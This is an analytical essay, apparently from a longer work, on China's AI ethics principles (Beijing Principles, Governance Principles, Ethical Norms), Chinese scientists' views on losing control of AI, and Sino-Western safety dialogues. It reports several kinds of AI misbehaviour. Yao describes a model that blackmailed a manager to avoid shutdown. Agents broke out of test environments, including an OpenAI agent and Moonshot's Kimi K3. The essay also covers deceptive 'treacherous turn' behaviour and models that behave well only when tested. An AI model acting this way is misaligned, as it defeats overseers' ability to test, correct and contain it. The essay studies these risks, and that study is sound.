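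The third document came from closer to the government. The science ministry set up Xue Lan's expert committee on AI governance in March 2019, and the committee issued eight Governance Principles on 17 June. DigiChina lists seven members, including Zeng and four others from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two were Yin Qi of the facial recognition company Megvii and Zhou Bowen, who was then at the online retailer JD.com and now directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written suggestions to the committee's first meeting.

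In the China Daily report *New principles in place for future AI growth*, Zhang (2019) described the result as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. The framework had more official weight than the Beijing Principles, but it was still advice.

The committee's text also differs slightly between languages. In DigiChina's translation, respect for human rights and "safeguarding societal security" are premises of AI development. The official English version, on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website, translates the second premise as "ensuring social security", which could be mistaken for a reference to pensions. It also mentions the UN's sustainable development goals, while DigiChina's translation mentions only "sustainable development". In both versions the committee calls for eliminating bias, but the official English adds "as much as possible".

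### The Ethical Norms of 2021

The same committee issued its Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021 to set out the Governance Principles in more detail. The 25 articles contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Under Article 25, the norms took effect on publication, although the policy database AGORA still labels them "proposed" in *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In practice they took effect only as advice, because the committee specified neither enforcement nor punishment, as CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out.

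The strongest passage is on human control. People may refuse an AI service, stop dealing with an AI system whenever they like and suspend its operation at any time. AI must always remain under "meaningful human control" in AGORA's text, though CSET's omits the word "meaningful". The committee also told everyone not to underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks.

Article 7 is more surprising. It covers people engaged in "management", which Article 2 defines to include making policy and law, so it applies to officials. They must respect privacy, freedom and dignity, and must not misuse their power to infringe people's legal rights. Asilomar clause 17 has a similar warning to people in control, which was lost in the Chinese version.

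### Clause by clause

The table compares the three main documents with the Asilomar clauses they most resemble or leave out. Quotations from the Governance Principles use DigiChina's translation, and those from the Ethical Norms use AGORA's text.

| Subject (Asilomar clause) | Beijing Principles, May 2019 | Governance Principles, June 2019 | Ethical Norms, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races between developers (5) | Reworded: cooperate to "avoid malicious AI race" | Missing; a general call for cooperation | Missing; a general call for cooperation |
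| Explaining failures and court decisions (7, 8) | Reworded as general transparency; courts missing | Reworded as general transparency; courts missing | Reworded as general transparency; courts missing |
| Value alignment (10) | Kept in brief: "conform to human values" | Kept in brief: "conform to human values, ethics, and morality" | Reworded: "common values of humankind", plus national and regional norms |
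| Liberty and personal data (13) | Reworded: respect for "freedom, autonomy"; informed consent | Partly missing: privacy and a right to choose, but not freedom | Reworded: freedom in Article 7, consent to data use in Article 3 |
| Shared prosperity (15) | Reworded: share benefits "to the greatest extent" | Reworded: "shared development" and smaller regional gaps | Reworded: fair sharing "in the whole society" |
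| Human choice over what to delegate (16) | Mostly missing; "controllability" only | Mostly missing; "controllability" only | Strengthened: rights to refuse, withdraw and suspend |
| Arms race in autonomous weapons (18) | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Catastrophic risk (21) | Reworded: research on "potential risks" | Reworded: research on "potential future risks" | Reworded: risk monitoring and early warning |
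| Runaway self-improvement (22) | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Superintelligence (23) | Reworded: research and "strategic designs" | Reworded: "increasingly advanced AI" | Missing |
| *Harmony* | Added: "Harmony and Cooperation" | Added: first principle | Added: "human-machine harmony" |
| *Agile governance* | Added in substance: "Adaptation and Moderation" | Added: eighth principle | Added: Article 5 |
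| *Secure/safe and controllable* | Added in substance: "Control Risks" | Added: fifth principle | Added: "controllability and trustworthiness" |

Successive documents said less about superintelligence. Zeng's team named it, the ministry's committee wrote of "increasingly advanced AI" three weeks later, and by 2021 the subject was no longer mentioned. Zeng sat on the committee, so its members must have known of the idea, but they may have found the word too exotic for a ministry. Only his team's document would count as covering the topic under the keyword test he had used in 2018.

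Only the Beijing Principles address AI races, and their reference to a "malicious" race is an odd qualification. The worry at Asilomar was that developers in a hurry would cut corners on safety, which they can do without malice. China could oppose a malicious race while still pursuing its official plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The word "freedom" appears in the Beijing Principles, the draft pledge and the Ethical Norms, but not in the Governance Principles. However, none of the four documents repeats the specific warning in Asilomar's clause 13 that using AI on personal data can threaten liberty. They also omit the courts, although the State Council's plan promoted AI for analysing evidence and cases, where an explanation would matter most to a defendant.

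The Chinese drafters' additions are harder to interpret. MERICS suspects that "human-machine harmony", read alongside the State Council's call to guide public opinion, may be meant to prepare society for more monitoring. Zeng's use of "harmony" has a simpler explanation, because he had argued in 2018 for designs that consider humans and future AI together, and his Harmonious Principles draw on Chinese philosophy. Officials may have liked the word for other reasons. "Agile governance" means adjusting the rules as the technology changes. The committee tied it to respect for the "natural laws" of AI development, which gives regulators a reason to hold back early on.

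### Can a machine be a moral subject?

Chinese philosophers were meanwhile debating whether an AI could be moral at all. Hou Naizhen of Hokkaido University surveyed the debate from July 2017 to January 2021 for Japanese readers in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (2022). The survey also covers the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. Chen Xiaoping, a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China, heads the committee. Hou dates the committee to May 2019, while *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) dates it to mid-2018. An article from December 2019 still describes it as "in preparation", and Hou found no concrete results from its work.

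Chen's own views are clearer. He thought AI could not come to rule humans in the short term, but that this was a long-term risk people must face through scientific research rather than speculation. He expected problems such as privacy leaks to disappear only as the technology and the industry developed, so he thought slowing the industry would delay the solutions. This is true of some faults in new products, but it is less convincing when a company profits from the fault.

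Most of the philosophers in Hou's survey deny that today's AI is a moral subject, meaning a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible. Duan Weiwen calls it a "pseudo-subject" because it imitates the functions of a mind without will or self-awareness. Liu Yongan argues that it lacks conscious experience. Dai Yibin agrees that a robot can't be a moral agent, but thinks people might still have obligations to it, for example if it can talk and looks after an old person who has grown attached to it. Zhao Tingyang considered a future machine that could invent language and reflect on its own workings as a whole. He thought it would be a mortal danger to humanity and proposed building in a self-destruct program.

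The liveliest exchange was about Confucian robots. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu, whose English paper of 2017 appeared in Chinese a year later, took three virtues from the *Analects* and made them into rules:

- Loyalty (*zhong*) comes first: a robot must fulfil the role it has been given.
- Reciprocity (*shu*) forbids it to do what people would most hate, if it has another option.
- Humaneness (*ren*) has it help people who are trying to become better, as long as the first two rules allow it, and refuse to help with evil.

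Liu tested the rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Under the rules, a robot driving the trolley should divert it, because that is its job, but any other robot should do nothing. No robot should push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. A self-driving car should protect its passengers and never sacrifice them to save others.

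Two Chinese critics objected. Wu Tongli thought Liu had reduced virtues that depend on context to a set of rules, and asked why a car should always put its passengers before a pregnant woman or a child in the road. Fang Xudong pointed to the *Mencius*, in which anyone who sees a small child about to fall into a well feels alarm and compassion. A robot whose role is to sweep the yard would go on sweeping under Liu's first rule, which is a serious problem for an ethics presented as Confucian. Liu accepted this result, arguing that when either course does harm, people would rather have a machine fail to act than act on its own judgement. Fang replied that a machine restricted in this way would hardly count as intelligent.

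In August 2019, a group of young scientists in Shanghai issued an eight-point declaration on matters such as privacy, robustness and transparency. The philosopher Yang Qingfeng criticised it for reducing ethical problems to technical ones.

### Ethics without force

The main Western criticism is that institutions can adopt principles like these without giving anything up, while China runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. MERICS makes this case in detail. Megvii, Yitu, SenseTime and CloudWalk have all been linked to software for tracking ethnic minorities, and the speech recognition company iFlytek has helped police monitor communications in minority languages. Even Alibaba developed facial recognition that could pick out Uighurs, the mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang in China's far west.

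Some of these companies were involved in the principles. Megvii was a founding member of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and its executive Yin Qi sat on the ministry's committee. MERICS lists Yitu among the members of the industry alliances behind the Beijing Principles and the draft pledge. The pledge would have committed members to testing their algorithms for racial and religious discrimination. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Megvii, Yitu, SenseTime and iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts US exports to listed companies, over their alleged role in repression in Xinjiang. It had already listed Huawei that May on other grounds.

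Critics sometimes call these companies "signatories", a slightly loose term because the companies took part mostly through alliances and committees. The Xinjiang listings also came four months after the Governance Principles. But the critics' charge doesn't depend on whether the companies signed anything. Megvii also had its own principles and an ethics committee to oversee them, and one of the committee's listed members told reporters that he had never joined.

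MERICS considers the concern for ethics real, though it coexists with mass surveillance. In its view, China's leaders see no contradiction because they rank security and stability above individual rights.

Defenders of the Chinese principles can answer that Western ones were voluntary too. Mittelstadt counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had produced such statements by 2019. Their principles resemble those of medical ethics, but he found that AI lacked four things medicine has: common aims and duties to the people served, a professional history, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. All four are missing in both California and Beijing.

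Chinese researchers themselves saw the gap between principles and practice. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, argue that engineers should turn ethical principles into software specifications and test models against those specifications before and after release. Huang Tiejun was also on the ministry's committee. Fairness is hard to specify because its definitions can conflict. One requires a program to make favorable decisions at the same rate for different groups, and another requires it to treat similar individuals alike. If one group of loan applicants has lower incomes, a bank may be unable to satisfy both. Wu and his colleagues report that nobody agrees on which definition is best, so a programmer told to "promote fairness and justice" still has to choose one.

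The other defence is that some of the Chinese principles later became government requirements. The draft pledge of 2019 promised ethical reviews, and the Norms of 2021 recommended them. The government has since required them for some research. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* describes the government's later draft measures on AI, which would require reviews of work that may threaten health, human dignity or public order. This sequence doesn't prove that the principles caused the rules, but officials had earlier texts to build on.

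Roberts and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, give the defenders some support. They found the Chinese principles similar to those of richer democracies, and they show that companies in China can be made to follow a voluntary document. A 2018 privacy standard was formally optional, yet Baidu and the payment company Alipay both had to overhaul their data policies because they hadn't complied with its "spirit". They also judged Chinese AI ethics to be mostly high-level principles without implementation, but that judgement needs updating because they finished in May 2020, before the Norms and the review rules.

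Their argument about accountability has held up better. They concede that European data protection law also has a vague exception for the public interest, but European courts can interpret and limit it. Chinese courts answer to the legislature and, in practice, to the Party, so privacy protection in China depends largely on what the government decides to collect.

One of their examples involves both a company and the state. WeDoctor, a health company backed by Tencent, partnered with local governments to give rural people free check-ups. The system linked the results to each patient's identity number without asking for consent, and the company used them to train its AI. The villagers may well have welcomed the check-ups, but they hadn't given the informed consent that the Beijing Principles call for.

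So the comparison with the West is a good answer to the complaint that Chinese principles were easy to issue, but it doesn't answer the complaint about surveillance well. The later rules help mainly against companies, which ordinary people have also challenged with some success. In 2019 a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for making him use facial recognition at the gate, and he won. Under Article 7 of the Ethical Norms, officials should respect freedom, but the article gives nobody a way to bring such a case against the police.

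## Do leading Chinese scientists think AI could escape human control?

Several of the most senior ones do, and a few wrote about it years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They disagree about how soon it might happen, whether a machine would first need something like consciousness, and whether an obedient machine could be very intelligent. Many other Chinese researchers and engineers consider the danger remote or give it little thought.

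### Before ChatGPT

In 2015, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later ran the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote that nothing fundamental stopped engineers from reproducing the workings of the human brain. He thought the resulting "superbrain" could overtake people because machines can work without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve themselves. He was fairly optimistic about this and hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humans, though he granted that it might be an angel or a devil, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts.

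Others found such talk silly. In 2017 Zhu Song-Chun, who then taught in California and now heads a Beijing institute for general AI, complained that people kept quoting a certain physicist on the end of humanity. He said the physicist had worked on black holes in the 1970s and had never studied AI. Zhu didn't name him, but he was clearly referring to Stephen Hawking.

In early 2018 Huang debated "strong AI" with Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning specialist at Nanjing University, in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. Strong AI usually means a machine with at least the general intelligence of a human, while "weak AI" does particular tasks. Zhou wrote that mainstream researchers weren't aiming for strong AI, and he recommended against actively working on it because of the concerns it raised. In the next issue Huang answered that humanity would never be satisfied with weak AI and that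 nothing could halt the evolution of intelligence. Zhou's description of the field is now out of date, since several Chinese companies openly pursue AGI, but people who want restraint still make his recommendation and are still told that the development of AI can't be stopped.

Huang then joined Gao Wen and five others to write *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), with funding from the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They reasoned that an AGI could learn to redesign itself, improving at this with each round, until people could no longer understand what it was doing. If such an "intelligence explosion" came without enough countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They also warned that an AGI that obeys people while it is weak may stop once it is stronger than they are, and that good behaviour in early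 tests doesn't show whether it will. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had called this the "treacherous turn", and Gao's group drew heavily on his book *Superintelligence*. Sheehan points out that these arguments weren't especially new, but that Gao's influence in technical and political circles made them notable.

The solutions Gao's group proposed are weaker than its account of the problem. The group wanted researchers to find out how models work inside, limit an AGI's actions with explicit rules, and have a monitor interrupt it when it misbehaves. It recognized that simple goals are risky, because a machine told to make people smile could stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. It therefore proposed giving AGI human values. It first called evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep the ones that score best, a "feasible route", but then admitted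 that this would be extremely difficult and might require simulating a whole brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the paper meandering and perhaps confused, and complains that "consciousness" means efficient learning in one place and dangerous evasion of human control in another. These criticisms are fair, but the paper is one of the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers, and the group said openly that Chinese academics and companies were paying more attention to developing AI than to making AGI safe.

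Other Chinese scientists rejected the idea that AI could escape human control, or thought it premature. The mathematician Xu Zongben expected autonomous intelligence to take several decades because the foundational mathematical problems were still unsolved. *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"* (2021), by Bin Liu of Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, treated the two as separate kinds of research, so that progress in one needn't lead to the other. On this view, a program that beats everyone at Go is not a step toward a machine that might want to escape human control.

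### What changed in 2023

ChatGPT made that separation harder to defend, because one program could now write essays, translate and produce computer code. Sheehan dates the first concern among China's scientific elite to about 2020, but says it stayed on the margins until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The discussion grew quickly in the first half of 2023. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had become a dean at Tsinghua, and Huang Tiejun both spoke publicly about safety. In June, BAAI devoted a full day of its annual conference to frontier AI safety, with discussions between prominent Chinese and Western computer scientists. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also spoke.

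A few days earlier, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading American AI companies signed it. The best-known Chinese signatories were Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi. Signing it is clear evidence that a scientist considers extinction possible, but the statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who agreed on little else could sign it.

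Andrew Yao's involvement probably mattered more inside China. Sheehan calls him perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist. Yao spent thirty years at American universities before he returned in 2004 and set up a very selective programme at Tsinghua. Graduates of the programme have founded leading AI start-ups. He had mentioned AI safety in talks since about 2020, but in 2023 he did so more often and more urgently. That October, he and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in writing a paper that warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

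The arguments changed less in 2023 than who was making them. Gao's group had already described runaway self-improvement, but seven people writing in an engineering journal were easier to ignore than Yao.

### How control might be lost

Zeng Yi worries about a superintelligence's motives. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding some might take decades. In a 2024 interview he said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. A builder with nothing against ants will still pour concrete over their nest. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects these and similar remarks. MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, so it had a strong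 reason to choose Zeng's most alarming lines.

In *Superintelligence development* (2026), a China Daily interview, Zeng says that if a superintelligence's goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. He also expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, today's main method of teaching values, to fail. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Zeng doesn't explain why it would stop working, but the usual reason is that people can't rate work they don't understand.

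Yao warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." His example was a model that got into a manager's emails and threatened the manager so that the company wouldn't shut it down. This closely matches an experiment that Anthropic had published a few weeks before, in which the company was fictional and the researchers had left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. The experiment is good evidence that a model can blackmail someone when it has few alternatives, though it is poor evidence of how often this would happen. Yao's concern applies even if such behaviour is uncommon, because developers decide whether a model is safe largely by watching what it does in tests, and a model that deceives its testers makes those tests much less useful.

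Zhang Bo, also at Tsinghua, helped found Chinese AI research in the 1970s. He thinks people have already lost control of AI. In a 2022 speech, shortly before ChatGPT's release, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became about as clever as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He meant that neural networks learn from data in ways their makers cannot fully explain or steer. The harms he had in mind were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons, a risk that developers now routinely test for. He has some commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems.

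Zhang Bo has also warned about superintelligence, but he says catastrophe would depend on machines developing "subjective consciousness". Zeng similarly expects a superintelligence to be conscious. Yao's example of a program sending a threatening email doesn't require consciousness. The difference may be partly a matter of wording. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that by consciousness Zhang means long-term goals, awareness of one's own situation and the ability to plan, which Western safety researchers usually discuss without mentioning consciousness.

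They disagree more seriously about obedience. Gao's group concluded in 2021 that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. Zhang Bo doubts that this is possible, because he thinks a machine needs "a certain degree of freedom and initiative" to become intelligent and therefore can't be under complete control. Zeng wants nearly the opposite of what Gao's group proposed. Since he expects a superintelligence to become self-aware, he hopes it will develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism and not merely follow rules that people impose. His slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* describe a move from preventing risk to "optimizing symbiosis".

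Each proposal has a weakness. A purely passive system would be less useful than its competitors, so companies would be tempted to build less passive ones. A machine that works out its own morality might arrive at one that people hate, and Zeng himself asks what would happen if a superintelligence turned out "super-malevolent". In April 2026 he told a panel organised by the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, so his hope for moral machines is better read as a research aim than as a prediction.

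### How soon, and what to do about it

Gao is less worried than his 2021 paper can make him sound. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for research to shift urgently towards safety. Gao's two positions are compatible, since one can think an intelligence explosion would be a disaster and still not expect one soon. Huang's forecasts have stayed close to 2045 for a decade. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can, far faster, and he wondered what would be left for people.

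The scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. In July, he too warned that AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference.

Zhou Bowen proposed the "AI-45° Law", which holds that AI capability and safety should advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph with one on each axis. It works well as a slogan against neglecting safety, but it has a problem as a law, because nobody has units for safety and the angle of the line depends on the scales chosen for the axes. Zhou and his colleagues also sorted safety methods into three layers. The lowest contains training that makes a model roughly follow human values, the middle contains methods that let people step in and correct the model, and in the top layer the model reflects on its own actions and values. *What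 do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that some methods are in odd layers and others are still research goals, so the layers are not a plan for making AGI safe. Still, Zhou has committed resources to safety research, and his laboratory is among the most active in China in the field.

Huang has been less consistent. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, but later called for speeding up defences without slowing work on capabilities. When an interviewer asked whether it was contradictory to advance both, he replied that one shouldn't blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but should build a stronger shield. (The Chinese word for "contradiction" is literally "spear-shield".) Elsewhere he has called for spending as much on managing the risks as on development, but doubted that anyone would. BAAI, which he has led as president and then chairman,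 hasn't become a major producer of safety research.

Xue Lan's contribution is mostly about institutions. On the Sanders panel he said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. He has signed the warning about extinction, but he relies on colleagues such as Yao for the technical judgement. Zhang Ya-Qin has been active as an organiser. In October 2023 he, Yao, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started a series of safety dialogues, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

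### The sceptics and the indifferent

Western scientists are also divided. Hinton warns that AI may take over, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, has called such fears absurd. An argument more particular to China is that the danger, if it exists, is in America. In September 2026, engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal (republished in Mint, 2026) that they still trailed American companies by months or more and that an existential threat looked distant. The reporters wrote that for some of these engineers the apocalypse felt like "a first-world problem". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab offered two explanations: people at the American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour, and Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society.

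Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, made a similar point that autumn. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. Speeding up is an odd way to approach a hazard, but Xu has a point about evidence. Engineers believe what they see in their own systems, and a Chinese developer who has only read about a misbehaving American model can reasonably wonder how much of the story is advertising.

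There is a better technical case for thinking the danger is distant. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Americans mainly fear AI systems that build better AI systems, in a loop that becomes too fast for people to control. Chinese companies are also working on this, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they think such a takeoff is a long way off. If the loop needs enormous numbers of chips, a company without them is safer from it, whatever its intentions.

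The argument is weaker for other ways control can fail, such as deception and breaking out of a test environment, because these don't require a takeoff. Thorbecke reports that in July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of its test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. She also cites an American security firm's finding that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had exploited a loophole in the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. And if Chinese models are only months behind, any safety that comes from the lag will be short-lived.

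The New York Times found a widespread view in Chinese technology circles and media that doomsday warnings are "fear marketing" by American companies that want to slow their competitors, according to a summary by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua, told the Times that people in the industry often ignore the subject because they think AI is at a very early stage and care mainly about capabilities and innovation. Another person quoted in the article asked how anyone could persuade the Party to fear a program inside a computer when the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity. Cutting the power would not stop a program that also had copies on servers abroad.

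The Times also suggested a cultural explanation, that stories like *Frankenstein*, in which a creation turns on its maker, seem foreign to Chinese researchers. Liang Fang of Concordia AI told the paper that Chinese thought treats people, and even AI, as part of nature, so technology seems more like a companion than a destroyer. This may describe a mood, but it explains little about the scientists' views, since Zeng draws on the same tradition of harmony and still warns of extinction. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang took the danger seriously enough to want a self-destruct program in advanced AI, and Ding devoted a whole newsletter issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, to his essay.

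Chinese company leaders are meanwhile getting more ambitious. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Beijing company Z.AI (also called Zhipu), told his employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that's right, it would explain much of the calm about AI escaping human control, because someone who expects AI to level off near human ability will worry much more about misuse and breakdowns than about a machine that outwits everyone.

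The views of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, are less clear. Thorbecke reports that he co-authored a 2026 company paper warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". That word could describe an agent that schemes against its users or one that deletes the wrong folder, and co-authoring a company paper is weak evidence of what Liang expects from superintelligence.

### The Beijing conference of June 2026

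BAAI's eighth annual conference opened on 12 June 2026, with more than 10,000 people on site and over five million watching online, according to a press release on Barchart (2026). Will Knight of the American magazine WIRED attended and wrote *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. He found sessions on topics from self-improving AI to humanoid robots. The guests included Whitfield Diffie, an inventor of modern cryptography.

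Knight's account on a WIRED podcast that summer was less alarming than the headline. He said safety was a major theme of the conference and came up often when he visited laboratories and companies, but much of the concern was about agents. Many people in China had quickly adopted OpenClaw, a popular agent, and then seen how it could go wrong. Researchers worried about hackers using such systems and about the systems "running amok", and some mentioned automated trading programs that might crash a financial market. Stephen Casper of MIT, one of the speakers, told Knight that almost everyone in AI could agree that the field "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Knight thought the concern was more about a disaster of that sort than about AI taking over.

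He also found people in China less taken with AGI than Americans and more interested in whether a system is useful. An agent that ignores instructions is a bad product, so businesses have a commercial reason to make AI safe, at least while the failures are visible. But a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested would look like a good product. The concerns Knight heard in Beijing therefore overlap only partly with Yao's and Zeng's.

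### Researchers who don't give speeches

All these views come from people chosen by a journalist, a conference or a translator. Zeng Yi and his colleague Kang Sun tried to reach a wider group in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023). Between 18 May and 14 July 2021, they collected 1,032 valid responses to an anonymous 13-question online questionnaire. They defined strong AI as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in all respects.

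About 77% of respondents thought strong AI should be developed, and 68% thought it would pose an existential risk to humanity. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% held both opinions. When Zeng and Sun asked an open question about the risks, the most common answer was that people might be unable to control strong AI. More than 76% of the AI specialists thought strong AI was achievable. They were also more optimistic than other respondents and less likely to see an existential risk.

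These numbers suggest that fear of losing control wasn't confined to a few famous professors, even before ChatGPT, but they can't show how common it was. Zeng and Sun spread the questionnaire partly through friends' groups on WeChat, China's main messaging app, so people who knew the researchers or liked the subject were probably more likely to answer. Fewer than 300 respondents worked in AI, and the largest group, at 38%, belonged to none of the scientific or academic categories. The question about existential risk also didn't ask for a probability, so someone who put it at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both answer yes. Anonymity helps in a country where people are careful about what they say in public, but it doesn't make the sample representative.

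Zeng and Sun also invited 63 people honoured by Chinese AI and computing organisations, the group closest to "leading scientists". Among those who answered, 72% (apparently 44 of 61) saw an existential risk. The group is too small for the difference from the overall 68% to be meaningful.

The answers about timing are even harder to use. Zeng and Sun write that around 90% of respondents expected strong AI by "after 2120", and they suggest that Chinese scholars may expect it later than foreign ones, whose comparable date in another survey was 2109. But "after 2120" is open-ended, so the 90% appears to be everyone who didn't answer "never". The honoured scientists also predicted what level AI that can adapt to its surroundings would reach by 2030. About a fifth chose the level of a fruit fly at most, and only 5%, or three people, chose the level of a human.

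## What have Chinese and Western researchers done together?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in the United States and China write more papers together than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most of the research had no foreign co-author. There was much less contact between institutions, but it grew after 2023, when Chinese and Western scientists began to sign joint statements about extreme risks.

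### Baidu, Cambridge and Beijing

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that American technology companies founded to develop good practice. On 16 October 2018 it announced that Baidu had joined, making Baidu its first member from mainland China. The Partnership on AI (2018) described Baidu as its first Chinese member, but WARC reported that a university in Hong Kong had joined earlier.

Baidu left the Partnership within two years of joining. The Partnership's director said the company had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, according to an extract on Slashdot (2020). That is not a convincing explanation, because Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated that corporate members each paid a low to middling six-figure sum, while Baidu had revenue of $15.4 billion in 2019. The analyst Paul Triolo told the magazine that China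 and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. No other Chinese company had joined after Baidu.

Academic contact lasted longer. In July 2019, researchers at Cambridge held a workshop with colleagues from Chinese, Japanese and other British institutions. It led to a paper by two of the Cambridge researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone, with Yang Liu, Zeng Yi and Zhe Liu. More workshops followed, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng chaired the third in December 2022 (CSER, *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance*, 2023).

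*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that people overrate deep conflicts of values as an obstacle to cooperation and underrate misunderstanding. Where values do differ, the paper says cooperation can still work, because countries don't need common rules for every use of AI and people can agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the philosophy behind it. It proposes modest remedies: translating key documents, exchanging researchers and writing joint research agendas.

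Misunderstandings were common. The Chinese version of the Asilomar Principles nearly reversed the meaning of one clause, and English readers thought a Chinese nickname for the principles was a demand for tough laws. Some participants in the 2019 workshop also knew of Western meetings about Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese participants, which made misunderstanding more likely.

But it is hard to name a project that failed because of a bad translation, and a better translation would not have kept Baidu in the Partnership. The argument also gives too little weight to a third obstacle, conflicting interests. Two governments can understand each other perfectly, share most of their values and still race because each wants to win. In the paper's own example of military AI, each country may gain an advantage from automating its weapons, although both end up less safe.

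The evidence is better for the claim about practical rules. Since 2023, people who would probably disagree about censorship have agreed that an AI system shouldn't copy itself without permission. But the organisers chose both the people and the subject, so this shows that willing participants can agree, and is weak evidence about everyone else.

### Oxford and Bletchley, 2023

In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Ó hÉigeartaigh compared such contacts to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met throughout the Cold War. AI's closest equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford.

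CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories of the first statement. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The group said that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. It wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. It also asked for red lines. The operators of any system that crossed one would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. This is feasible when a model runs on one company's servers, but close to impossible once thousands of people have downloaded it. Finally, the group called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

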